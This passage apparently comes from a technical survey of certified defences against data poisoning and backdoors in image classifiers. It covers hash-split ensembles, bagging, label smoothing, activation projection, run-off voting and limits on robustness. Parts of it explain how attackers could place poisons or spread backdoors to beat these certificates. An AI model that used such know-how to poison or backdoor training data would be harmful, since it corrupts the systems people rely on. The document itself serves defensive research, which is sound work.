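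The weakness is that the intervals grow even when real models would not drift apart. In the mean example again, with loss (θ − x)² and a step size of 0.1, an ordinary step shrinks the difference between two training runs on the same data to 0.8 times its size, because the larger θ also has the larger gradient. The interval update pairs the lower end with the largest gradient and the upper end with the smallest, as if the gradient didn't depend on θ, so the width is multiplied by 1.2. If a poison causes a difference of 0.00078 and no further poison appears, the real difference practically vanishes after 50 steps, while the interval grows to a width of about 7.

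The bounds are also loose because the method assumes the worst poisons separately for each parameter, though no single set of poisons could be the worst for all of them. They weaken quickly as a network gets deeper and are especially loose for problems with many classes. Sosnin and colleagues therefore often had to use larger batches or fewer epochs than usual to get a meaningful guarantee. Stricter clipping narrows the bounds on the gradients but may stop the model from learning well.

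They got useful results when they trained only the last layers of a network. In one test, they took a classifier of retinal scans that had learned every class except the rarest, then trained it further with that class added. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them from the new class. When the poisoning only changed labels, the certified accuracy stayed above the original classifier's accuracy until about 600 scans per batch were poisoned. Unlike most poisoning budgets in the field, these are per batch, so they aren't directly comparable with budgets for a whole training set.

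Sosnin and colleagues compared their method with Levine and Feizi's hash-split ensemble on the MNIST digits under label flips. Their method's certified accuracy was no higher than the ensemble's at any number of flips, but it used one model, while the ensemble required training and storing 3,000.

### Projecting a backdoor out of the activations

All the defences so far act on training. Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines*, leave a backdoored network as it is and intervene when someone uses it. They work on its activations, the numbers that a layer computes for an input. At the last convolutional layer of an image network, the defender records the average activations on clean images and subtracts them from the activations on images that carry the trigger. The defender then finds the main directions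 in which these differences vary. For every later input with activations h, the network uses

h(new) = h − 0.78 × (projection of h onto those directions)

Removing the whole projection would lower accuracy more, because legitimate features partly lie in the same directions. Removing too many directions lowers accuracy for the same reason. On one network with four triggers, removing one direction left the attack success rate at 50.25%, while removing 18 reduced it to 1.15% and kept accuracy at 94.04%. Removing 100 gave the same attack success rate as removing 18, but accuracy fell to 57%.

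Chatterjee and colleagues tested six networks on CIFAR-10, with two to eight triggers in each. The defence lowered the attacks' success rate from between 94.2% and 99.8% to an average of 2.07%, and reduced accuracy by an average of 1.24 percentage points. It added less than a tenth of a millisecond per use and required no retraining. Accuracy fell further in some vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, to as low as 87.5% with eight triggers and the heaviest poisoning.

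The defender must already have images that carry the attacker's triggers, but most victims of a backdoor don't know that one exists. Chatterjee and colleagues describe this assumption as close to having an oracle. They relaxed it by computing the directions from four types of trigger and testing on four others. Attacks using the unfamiliar triggers still succeeded only 2.14% of the time, which suggests that different triggers for the same wrong label leave similar traces. A defender with no triggered images still couldn't compute the directions.

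Other defences that used the same triggered images to retrain the network did almost as well, with average attack success rates between 1.9% and 4.35%. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from having the images, and projection's main benefit is that it avoids retraining. Chatterjee and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attacker, but they expect that such an attacker could spread the backdoor over more than 18 directions, so that a fixed projection would miss part of it.

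## Splitting the training set by hash and voting, 2020 to 2021

Clipping, filtering and adversarial training all produce a single model, and any poison that gets past them can influence it. Deep Partition Aggregation, the hash-split ensemble that Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, lets each poison affect only one or two of its models. Each prediction therefore gets its own certificate, which covers any insertions and deletions and works with neural networks.

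### From one training set to many models

The defender chooses the number of parts, k, and then does the following:

1. Compute a hash value for every training example. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. Divide the hash value by k and use the remainder as the number of the part that the example joins.
3. Sort the examples within each part by their pixel values and labels.
4. Train one base model on each part, using the part's number as the seed of the random number generator.
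5. Give a new input to all k base models and count the votes for each class.
6. Return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one with the smaller class index, which is its number in the list of classes.

With k = 50, an image whose pixel values sum to 300,217 goes into part 17, and inserting or deleting other images can't move it to another part. The parts should also be roughly equal in size, so the hash values need to spread over a range much larger than k.

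Identical images have the same hash, so all copies of an image go into the same part. The copied coats and dresses that got past clipping could therefore corrupt at most three votes, unless the attacker added a little noise to each copy to change its pixel sum.

Sorting and fixed seeds make training repeatable. A neural network normally starts from random parameters and processes its examples in random order, so two runs on the same part can produce models that vote differently. The certificate relies on an unchanged part always giving the same vote.

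The proof doesn't require a different seed for each part, but using different seeds usually made the ensemble more accurate. In one test with 3,000 base models on MNIST, ensemble accuracy was 91.60% with a shared seed and 93.90% with different seeds, even though the individual models were slightly less accurate with different seeds. Levine and Feizi attribute the difference to a shared seed making the models' errors more alike, possibly because the seed also controls how the training images are cropped.

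Poisons can also affect other parts in less obvious ways. Levine and Feizi borrowed a network design whose code scaled inputs using statistics from the entire training set, even when training on a small subset. One extreme image would have changed those statistics and therefore every base model, so they computed the statistics separately for each part. The same problem would arise if a defender used the whole training set to choose the learning rate.

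### The certificate and its proof

Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning class and n₂ the number for the runner-up. Let t be 1 if the runner-up has the smaller class index, and 0 otherwise. The certificate is

(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

If several classes are close behind the winner, the defender computes this for each of them and takes the smallest result. The proof has four steps:

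1. An inserted or deleted example belongs to exactly one part. All the other parts contain the same examples as before.
2. A part with the same examples produces the same model and so the same vote. Therefore r insertions or deletions change at most r votes.
3. At worst, each changed vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After r changes, the lead is still at least n₁ − n₂ − 2r.
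4. The winner stays ahead if this number is at least 1. If the winner has the smaller class index, 0 is enough, because it also wins a tie. Solving for r gives the formula.

Suppose 50 models classify an image of a road sign. Thirty vote for "stop", 12 for "speed limit" and 8 for other signs. Nine poisons in nine different parts can at worst make the vote 21 to 21, and the class with the smaller index wins a tie. The certificate is therefore 9 if "stop" has the smaller index. If "speed limit" does, the certificate is 8, because 8 poisons still leave "stop" ahead by at least 22 to 20.

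A certificate of 9 covers only four altered images, because an altered image may move to another part and change two votes. A flipped label also counts as two changes in the symmetric difference, but it can change only one vote. The hash uses the pixel sum and ignores the label, so the image stays in its part. With this hash function, a certificate of 9 covers nine label flips.

The proof assumes that every poison enters the part where it is most useful to the attacker and controls that part's vote completely. Hammoudeh (2023), in *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, points out that the second assumption is pessimistic. One poison among a thousand images won't usually give an attacker full control of a model, particularly a simple one such as a linear classifier. An attacker may therefore need many more poisons than the certificate specifies.

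### When the training set is already poisoned

Turning the poisoned training set back into the clean one takes no more changes than the attacker made, so the defender can compute the certificate from the data they received. If the vote on that data has a certificate of 9 and the attacker made at most 9 changes, the clean data would have given the same prediction.

In the blog post *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, Rosenfeld (2020) describes this kind of guarantee as "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". He considers it suitable for decisions about loans or parole, where people want to know that nobody manipulated the data to force a particular outcome.

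A large certificate isn't evidence that the data are clean. If an attacker corrupts 40 of the 50 parts, the ensemble may classify the stop sign as a speed limit by 40 votes to 10, with a certificate of 15. This means only that 15 more changes couldn't alter the answer, and the clean training set is much further away than that. An attacker with few poisons can also lower a certificate without changing the prediction, by at most one per poison. Five poisons could turn 30 votes against 12 into 25 against 17, which reduces the certificate from 9 to 4.

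Suppose an ensemble classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign, and the certificate for that image is 9. Then nine or fewer poisoned samples can't have caused the error. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore counts backdoors among the attacks that such ensembles withstand, assuming the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data.

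In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) wanted to guarantee that predictions are correct. They point out that a learner that ignores its training data and always answers "negative" would be certified against any number of poisons. They assume that the correct rule belongs to a known family and labels every clean example correctly. If an attacker corrupts at most 1% of the training set, the correct rule still fits at least 99% of it. The learner therefore considers every rule in the family that fits at least 99% of the data. If these rules all give a new input the same label, that label must be correct.

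This is a stronger guarantee, but it depends on an assumption that a defender can't easily check. It also seems hard to use with large neural networks. A network flexible enough to learn exceptions can often fit nearly all the training data whichever label it gives the new input, so the rules would rarely all agree.

### How many parts?

Levine and Feizi ran their tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10, and a German collection of 39,209 photographs of 43 kinds of road sign. Their main measure is the median certificate, the budget at which certified accuracy is 50%.

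| Dataset | Parts (k) | Images per part | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| Road signs | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
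| Road signs | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

The accuracies are for clean data. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the ensemble is right less than half the time even without poisons, so it has no median certificate.

A vote among weak models can still be accurate. Each MNIST model in the second row was trained on about two images per digit and was right only half the time. If the wrong votes were spread evenly over the other nine digits, the correct digit would receive about 1,486 of the 3,000 votes and each of the others about 168, giving a certificate of 659. The measured median certificate was lower, probably because a sloppy 4 gets many votes for 9 and few for 0.

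The certificate can't exceed half the number of parts, so large certificates require many parts, but more parts leave less data for each model. Going from 50 to 250 parts on CIFAR-10 raises the maximum certificate from 25 to 125, but the median falls from 9 to 5 because the winning class leads by a much smaller share of the votes. On the road signs, each model gets about 18 images per class with 50 parts and only about nine with 100, which was apparently too few. Evening out the brightness of the photographs, which gives the models less variation to learn, raised the median certificate with 50 parts from 20 to 23.

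Nine changes are 0.018% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The 500 images that Geiping and colleagues altered for gradient matching count as 1,000 changes in the symmetric difference, more than a hundred times the median certificate. The proof doesn't cover an attack of that size, though the ensemble might still withstand it. The defender also loses a lot of accuracy, since the ensemble misclassifies about 30% of clean images. On MNIST, 509 changes are 0.85% of the training set, and accuracy remains above 93%.

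These results are somewhat pessimistic because certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of poisons for each test image. In a real attack, the same poisoned training set applies to every image, and nine poisons that change the prediction on one image may not change it on another.

More data helps against a fixed number of poisons, because the defender can add parts without making them smaller. It doesn't help in the same way against a fixed share. If the attacker makes changes equal to 1% of the examples, the defender needs at least twice as many parts as changes to certify against them. That leaves at most 50 examples per part, whether the training set has 50,000 examples or 50 million. The ensemble can then work only if models can learn the task from 50 examples.

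The number of poisons an attacker can place may also grow with the training set, but more slowly. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) proves that, in this case, any family of rules that can be learned from clean data can still be learned under targeted attacks, provided that the attacker doesn't know the learner's random choices. Hash splitting gives an idea of why. Suppose the attacker can place 1,000 poisons in a million examples and 10,000 in a hundred million. The defender can split the first set into 10,000 parts of 100 examples and the second into 100,000 parts of 1,000. At most a tenth of the models are corrupted in both cases, but each model in the second case has ten times as much data.

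*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation comes within a constant factor of that limit, as long as its base models need as little data as possible to learn. Later defences tried to get larger certificates by letting the parts overlap, as in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), or by adding a second round of voting.

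Each example is used to train only one model, which limits the total training time. Training the 50 models for CIFAR-10 took about an hour and a quarter in total on one graphics processor, and training the 3,000 for MNIST took about 13 and a half hours. The work can also be split across several processors. After training, every prediction still requires running all k models.

### Voting over noisy labels

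A few months before Deep Partition Aggregation, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) published *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. They describe their certificates as the first for individual predictions against any kind of poisoning, though the certificates cover only attacks that flip labels. Randomised smoothing usually protects a finished model by adding random noise to an input many times and taking a vote. They applied the noise to the training labels instead.

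In principle, the defender flips each label at random with probability q, trains a model on the result, and repeats this many times. The attacker's flips then matter less, because the random flips can produce the same noisy labels from the clean data and from the poisoned data, only with somewhat different probabilities. With two classes and a share p of the votes for the winner, the prediction is safe against r flips if

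r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2 × (1 − 2q) × ln(q / (1 − q)))

For q = 0.4, a vote share of 90% certifies 6 flips, 99% certifies 19 and 99.9% certifies 34. A larger q raises the certificate for a given vote share but makes the labels less informative, so the vote is likely to be closer. Rosenfeld and colleagues also derived an exact version of the bound, which certifies about twice as many flips but takes more computation.

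A certificate of 200 flips at q = 0.4 would require fewer than about two in a thousand trillion votes to go the other way, which no defender could establish by training models and counting their votes. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided sampling by using a linear classifier fitted by least squares on fixed features. For a given test input, its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, which are 0 or 1, and it predicts class 1 if the sum is at least 1/2. The weights depend only on the inputs, so the defender can compute them without knowing which labels are false. Random flips then change independent terms of the sum, and the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, limits the probability that the sum ends up on the other side of 1/2. Because this bound is calculated without sampling, the certificate is certain even though the flips are random.

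The features have to come from a source that the false labels can't affect. For CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues used SimCLR, a method that learns features from images without labels. For the photographs of dogs and fish, they used a network trained on other ImageNet classes.

On the task of telling dogs from fish, flipping at most 23 of the 1,800 labels was enough to change an undefended network's prediction on more than 99% of the test images. Against up to 23 flips, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3%. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips and stayed above chance (10% for ten classes) up to 427 flips.

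### Using all the inputs but few of the labels

Levine and Feizi's second defence, Semi-Supervised Deep Partition Aggregation (SS-DPA), defends against the same kind of attacker, who can falsify only labels. Every base model can therefore safely use all the training images, as long as it uses only the labels in its own part. The defender first trains one network on all the images, without their labels, to learn useful features. Each base model then trains on these features with the labels of its part.

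This version assumes that an attacker can change labels but not images, so it doesn't need a hash function. The defender sorts all the images by pixel values and assigns them to the parts in turn, which makes the parts as equal in size as possible. A false label can't change the order, so a flip still affects only one vote. With 3,000 parts on MNIST, this method gave a median certificate of 645 flips, compared with 606 for hashing. Equal parts help because a model loses more accuracy when its part is too small than another gains when its part is too large.

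The shared features made a much bigger difference. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 model has about 50 labelled images. Models that learned from those images alone were right 23.20% of the time, compared with 75.83% for models that used the shared features. The ensemble's median certificate was 392 flips, or 0.78% of the labels, with a clean accuracy of 89.02%. On MNIST, the median certificate was 645 flips, with an accuracy of 93.90%. On the road signs, 400 parts gave a median certificate of 176 flips and an accuracy of 95.80%. The CIFAR-10 median is more than twice that of Rosenfeld and colleagues, and the MNIST median is more than three times theirs, since their label smoothing certified fewer than 200 flips on MNIST.

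The certificates don't cover an attacker who can insert or alter images, because one poisoned image could change the shared features and so affect every base model. Anyone who trains on images from untrusted sources needs the weaker general version.

The most extreme result comes from telling the digits 1 and 7 apart. Levine and Feizi put each of the 13,007 labels in its own part. They first split the images into two clusters without using labels, and the clusters largely matched the two digits. The labels were then needed only to identify which cluster was the 1s and which was the 7s. This ensemble was 95.5% accurate, and every correct answer was certified against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels. No method that relies on a majority of labels could withstand flips to more than half of them. The result depends on an unusually easy task, but it shows how many flips an ensemble can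 withstand when it needs very little information from the labels.

### Certified bagging

In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) used a different method to certify robustness against insertions, deletions and alterations. They used bagging, which Biggio and colleagues had proposed as a defence in 2011, but drew much smaller samples. A sample of 100 from the 60,000 MNIST images has only a 0.17% chance of including a given poisoned image.

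If an attacker alters r of n training examples, a random sample of s examples contains none of them with probability (1 − r/n)ˢ. At worst, every model whose sample contains a poison switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up. So the winner is safe if its lead, as a share of all votes, is more than

2 × (1 − (1 − r/n)ˢ)

For 100 altered images and samples of 100, the required lead is about 31 percentage points. Jia and colleagues proved that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about how the base models learn. Smaller samples raise the certificate for a given lead but make each model less accurate, much as extra parts do in a hash-split ensemble.

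The formula uses the vote over all 60,000¹⁰⁰ possible samples, so Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models and estimated the full vote statistically. They set the permitted error so that the chance of even one false certificate among the 10,000 test images was at most 0.1%. The proof for Deep Partition Aggregation has no such chance of error. Jia and colleagues' calculation also assumes that the random samples are independent of the data. An attacker who could predict which positions in the training set the defender would draw most often could put the poisons there, so the draws have to stay secret, whereas the hash function in Deep Partition Aggregation can be public.

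With samples of 100, the bagging ensemble had a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST against 100 poisons. An altered image counts as one poison here but as two in Levine and Feizi's work, so a bagging certificate of 100 alterations corresponds to a hash-split certificate of 200. Levine and Feizi nevertheless report larger median certificates for their method on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Random samples and separate parts of the training set offer similar protection when there are few poisons. In Levine and Feizi's example, each model uses 50 of 60,000 labels and the attacker flips 200. Random sampling without repeats exposes 15.4% of the models to a false label, and separate parts expose at most 16.7%. The difference is small because two of the 200 flips would rarely land in the same random sample. Separate parts let the defender count votes exactly instead of estimating.

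Bagging also works without repeatable training, and it lets the defender choose the sample size and the number of models separately, whereas in a hash-split ensemble choosing one fixes the other. Jia and colleagues improved their CIFAR-10 results considerably by training the base models on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They assumed that nobody had poisoned that network, since every base model depended on it.

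Jia and colleagues also compared bagging with older methods on the digits 1 and 7. With samples of 50 images, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95% against 50 poisons, while differentially private training and a form of randomised smoothing both had 0%. The result for differential privacy is unsurprising, because at the privacy parameter they used (0.3), 50 poisons can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by up to e¹⁵, or more than three million. The comparison was less fair to smoothing, whose certificate counts changed pixels and labels. They converted that count into whole images by dividing by 785, the number of pixels in an image plus its label.

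## Larger guarantees from the same votes, 2022 to 2023

The certificate of a hash-split ensemble depends only on the gap in votes between the winning class and its closest rivals. In 2022 and 2023, researchers proved larger guarantees by also using other information, such as which models a poison can reach and which class each model ranks second.

### Sharing each example among several models

Wang, Levine and Feizi introduced Finite Aggregation in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. The defender chooses two numbers, k and d, and then does the following:

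1. Split the training set into k × d small pieces with a hash function.
2. Copy each piece into d of k × d training subsets by a second fixed rule, so that every subset receives d pieces.
3. Train one base model on each subset and take a vote among all k × d models.

Each model is trained on about 1/k of the data, as in Deep Partition Aggregation with k parts. When d = 1, the two methods are identical.

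A poison falls into one piece and so reaches d models. That is still a share of 1/k of all the models, which seems to gain the defender nothing. If all d models switched from the winner to the runner-up, the lead would shrink by 2d votes. But that can happen only if all d models vote for the winner to begin with. A model that votes for a third class has no vote to take away from the winner, so switching it shrinks the lead by one. A model that already votes for the runner-up can do no further harm. The defender knows which models each piece reaches, and can therefore calculate

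harm of a piece = 2 × (its models that vote for the winner) + (its models that vote for a third class)

The prediction is safe against r insertions or deletions if the r largest harms add up to at most n₁ − n₂ − t, where the symbols mean the same as in the basic certificate. The defender repeats the calculation for every rival class.

Take k = 3 and d = 3, which gives nine pieces and nine models. Suppose piece 1 goes to models 1, 2 and 3, piece 2 to models 2, 3 and 4, and so on in a circle, so that piece 9 goes to models 9, 1 and 2. (The real method picks the spacing with a pseudo-random generator and a fixed seed.) For a picture of a stop sign, the models vote as follows:

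| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | stop | stop | speed limit | stop | stop | yield | stop | stop | no entry |

"Stop" leads "speed limit" by 6 votes to 1, and we assume it wins ties. A certificate based on the gap alone would be 0, because one poison could move three votes and make the count 3 to 4. But any three neighbouring models include one that doesn't vote for "stop", so one poison can take at most two votes from it. The attacker's best choice is a piece such as number 4, which reaches models 4, 5 and 6 and has a harm of 5. The vote becomes 4 to 4, "stop" wins the tie, and the certificate is 1. In Deep Partition Aggregation with three models, two voting for "stop" and one for "speed limit", a single poison would be enough to change the result.

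With several poisons the calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because two pieces can share a model and the sum then counts that model twice.

The gains were modest. With k = 50 and d = 32 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy against ten insertions or deletions rose from 46.44% to 50.31%. The largest gains on the other datasets were from 30.19% to 34.96% on the road signs (k = 100, 15 changes) and from 77.12% to 80.17% on MNIST (k = 1,200, 300 changes). Accuracy on clean data hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the new calculation raised the certificate for 38% of the test images, usually by one change, and the defender had to train 1,600 models instead of 50.

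As d grows, the subsets increasingly resemble random samples in which each example appears with probability 1/k. Finite Aggregation therefore lies between hash splitting and certified bagging. Wang, Levine and Feizi argue that it combines the advantages of both, since it counts votes exactly while bagging has to estimate them. Each bagging certificate also has a small chance of being false, so the chance of at least one false certificate grows as a deployed model makes more predictions.

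### One set of poisons for the whole test set

Certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could choose new poisons for every test image. Suppose five models, each trained on its own part of the data, classify two images. On each image the correct class gets two votes, three other classes get one each, and the correct class wins ties. Models 1 and 2 are right about the first image, and models 4 and 5 about the second. One poison in part 1 or 2 can change the first prediction, and one in part 4 or 5 can change the second, so both certificates are 0 even though no single poison can change both predictions.

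Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, worked out how many predictions one set of poisons can change together. For a hash-split ensemble the problem is:

choose a set A of at most r parts to maximise the number of test inputs whose prediction changes

A prediction changes if some rival overtakes the winner after these adjustments:

winner's votes = original votes − models in A that voted for the winner

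rival's votes = original votes + models in A that did not vote for the rival

Here r is the budget, and an alteration again counts twice. The collective certificate is the number of test inputs minus the maximum, which is the minimum number of predictions that survive any attack within the budget.

Finding the maximum is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. With 50 parts and a budget of 10, there are already about ten billion sets to choose from. Chen and colleagues gave a commercial solver two seconds per test input. A solver that runs out of time still returns an upper bound on the damage, so the certificate remains valid but is weaker than it could be. They also left out the inputs whose individual certificates already covered the budget, split the rest into groups, solved each group separately and added up the results. The sum is still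 a valid upper bound because it lets the attacker use a different set of poisons for each group, which a real attacker could not do. With one input per group, this method gives the same result as the individual certificates.

On a two-class dataset about electricity prices, with 20 models and a budget of one change, individual certificates left 142 of 10,000 predictions open to attack. Chen and colleagues showed that no single attack could change more than 85 of them. On CIFAR-10, with 50 models and ten changes, solving in groups raised the guaranteed accuracy from 47.05% to 51.13%. The advantage shrinks as the budget grows, because an attacker who can make more changes can find a combination that affects most of the vulnerable predictions together. On a dataset of bank customers, with 20 models, the collective calculation reduced the number of changeable predictions by 29.7% for one change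 but by only 4.6% for five.

A collective certificate gives the number of predictions that survive an attack, without identifying them. It is useful against an indiscriminate attack on a whole test set, but it does not help a particular loan applicant who wants to know whether an attacker changed the decision on their loan.

The same paper proposed hash bagging to fix a weakness in ordinary bagging that arises when the attacker knows which examples are in each sample. If 50 models each draw a random 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, each image appears in one sample on average, but about 160 images appear in five or more. An attacker who alters a handful of these can change the training data of over half the models. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 50 models, ordinary bagging could not guarantee any correct predictions once the attacker could make five changes.

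Hash bagging draws the samples with hash functions instead. For samples of 3,000 from 60,000 examples, one hash function splits the data into 20 separate parts. A defender who wants 40 models uses a second hash function to split the same data into 20 more. Each example then belongs to one part per function, so an inserted example reaches at most two of the 40 models. Deep Partition Aggregation is the special case with one function.

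Hash bagging, like ordinary bagging, lets the defender choose the number of models and the size of their training sets separately. Its guarantees were strongest when the training sets didn't overlap, as in Deep Partition Aggregation, and declined slightly when more models were added. Hash bagging is therefore a large improvement on ordinary bagging, but it doesn't by itself beat the plain hash split.

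### A second round of voting

In the earlier example of 50 models, 30 voted for "stop", 12 for "speed limit" and 8 for other signs. Those eight votes do nothing for the winner, even if most of the eight models consider "stop" far more likely than "speed limit". Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, put them to use. A neural network computes a score for every class, so a model that prefers a third class still has a preference between the leading two. The ensemble votes twice:

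1. Each model votes for the class it scores highest, and the two classes with the most votes go through.
2. Each model votes for whichever of those two classes it scores higher, and the class with more votes wins.

If seven of the eight models score "stop" above "speed limit", the second round ends 37 to 13.

An attacker can defeat "stop" in either round. To eliminate it in the first, the attacker must put two other signs above it. Suppose five of the eight other votes were for "yield" and three for "no entry", and that "stop" wins ties. Each poison takes a vote from "stop" and gives it to one of the two rivals, which closes that rival's gap by two and the other rival's gap by one. Rezaei and colleagues find the split that needs the fewest poisons by dynamic programming, which solves the problem for small gaps first and builds up to larger ones. Here the attacker needs 15 poisons, which leave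 "stop" with 15 votes and "speed limit" and "yield" with 16 each.

The attacker's other option is to let "stop" reach the second round and beat it there. "Speed limit" is already in the second round and needs 13 poisons to turn a 37 to 13 loss into a 26 to 24 win. "Yield" first needs four poisons to overtake "speed limit" in round one, and then has to beat "stop". If "stop" leads "yield" by 40 to 10 in a direct contest, that takes 16. The same poisons might serve both purposes, so the proof uses only the larger number, 16. An attacker may therefore have a reason to take votes from the runner-up, which never helps in a plain vote.

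The smallest of these attacks needs 13 poisons, so the prediction is safe against 12, whereas the plain vote's certificate was 9. But the run-off can lower the certificate. If all eight models had preferred "speed limit", the second round would have ended 30 to 20 and the certificate would have dropped to 5. Rezaei and colleagues report that accuracy on clean data sometimes falls slightly, because the second round uses votes from models that got the image wrong.

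The run-off needs no extra training. According to Rezaei and colleagues, it raises certified accuracy by up to 3 or 4 percentage points. They also tested it on a "boosted" hash-split ensemble, an idea they credit to an anonymous reviewer. This ensemble trains d networks on each part, with different random seeds, and averages their scores into one vote. A poison still affects only one part, and averaging makes each part's vote more reliable. The table shows certified accuracy at large budgets. Finite Aggregation and the boosted ensembles train d times as many networks as the other methods in the table.

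| Dataset, parts (k) and budget | d | Plain vote | Finite Aggregation | Plain + run-off | Boosted | Boosted + run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 parts, 500 changes | 16 | 32.42% | 31.97% | 37.15% | 41.32% | 44.81% |
| Road signs, 50 parts, 22 changes | 16 | 37.73% | 35.54% | 39.18% | 48.61% | 49.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 parts, 20 changes | 16 | 19.36% | 19.90% | 21.30% | 25.97% | 27.47% |
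| CIFAR-10, 50 parts, 20 changes | 32 | 19.36% | 19.93% | 21.30% | 46.95% | 47.61% |

The boosted ensemble with a run-off gains about 12 to 27 points over Finite Aggregation, but most of this comes from the extra training. The run-off contributes 0.66 of the 27.68 points in the last row.

The last row is also odd. Going from 16 to 32 networks per part raised the boosted ensemble's certified accuracy by 21 points, but the same doubling on the road signs changed it by less than one point, as did doubling from 8 to 16 on CIFAR-10 with 250 parts. Averaging more networks usually brings diminishing gains, so something else may have differed between the two CIFAR-10 runs. The 12-to-14-point gains on the other two datasets are probably a better guide.

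The run-off on a plain ensemble seems to offer the best trade-off between guarantees and training time. At large budgets it beat Finite Aggregation in every row above, with a sixteenth or less of the training. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, training took about 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16. At small budgets Finite Aggregation was often ahead. With 50 parts and five changes on CIFAR-10, Finite Aggregation with d = 32 certified 61.31% of the images, while the run-off certified 59.80%.

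### How many poisons could any defence withstand?

These methods all get somewhat larger guarantees from the same votes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, by the three researchers behind Finite Aggregation, proposes a limit on what any defence can achieve. For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which any learner can get the answer right with some fixed probability. The conjecture is that, on a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisons. Beyond that, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data, and can insert and delete examples, can make the defence do no better than guessing. With N = 50,000 and n = 1,000, the limit would be 50 poisons times an unknown constant.

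The intuition is that if N/n of the N training examples are poisoned, a random sample of n examples contains one poisoned example on average. So a learner that sees just enough data to learn the answer will probably see a poisoned example too.

The more formal argument compares two possible distributions of clean data, U and V, that imply different answers for the test input. Let δ be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is possible to draw examples from U and V in pairs, such that the two members of a pair differ only with probability δ. This has two consequences:

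- The chance that n pairs contain any difference is at most n × δ. A learner therefore needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell U from V.
- An attacker who swaps one member of each pair for the other turns N examples from U into N examples from V, and has to change only δ × N of them on average. After that, no learner can tell that the data came from U.

If δ is 0.02, learning takes at least about 50 examples, and changing 2% of the data is enough to hide the answer.

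The paper works through three cases. In the first, a learner must memorise unrelated labels for m different inputs. With m = 1,000 and 50,000 examples, each input appears about 50 times. A learner needs on the order of 1,000 examples before it has probably seen a particular input, and an attacker can stop it from learning that input's label by deleting the 50 copies. In the second case, the learner can already sort inputs into k groups and only needs to learn each group's label. That takes on the order of k examples, and an attacker can defeat it by swapping the labels of two groups, which changes 2/k of the data. The third case has k classes whose inputs are normally distributed around different centres.

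But the general argument has a gap, because it shows only that learning takes at least about 1/δ examples, and learning can take many more. Suppose a learner only has to find the more common of two labels for some input, and the right label makes up 51% of the labels. The learner needs about 4,000 examples to be right nine times out of ten, so for a million examples the conjecture puts the limit on the order of 250 poisons. Yet the right label leads by about 20,000 in those million examples, so an attacker would have to insert about that many wrong labels to reverse the majority. This discrepancy grows as the labels approach an even split. The conjecture therefore seems to need data with little label noise, or a constant that varies with the task. The proof for normally distributed classes gives only a lower limit on n, so it has a similar weakness when two centres are almost equally far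 from the test input.

A defender whose learner needs only n examples can split the data into N/n parts. If the correct class then leads by, for example, 60% of the votes, the certificate is about 30% of N/n. For tasks where the conjecture holds, this is within a constant factor of the limit, so better voting can improve only the constant, and larger gains require base models that learn from less data.

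Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this by training the base models with AutoAugment, a set of recipes for randomly distorting training images. The models matched their earlier accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of it on the road signs, so the defender could split the training set into more, smaller parts. For similar certified accuracy, the ensemble withstood roughly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on the road signs. The models also trained for 600 to 1,000 passes through their data instead of 200, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation. One of the two recipes used for CIFAR-10 was made for that dataset, which could in principle let information leak between the parts, but a recipe made for ImageNet worked about as well.

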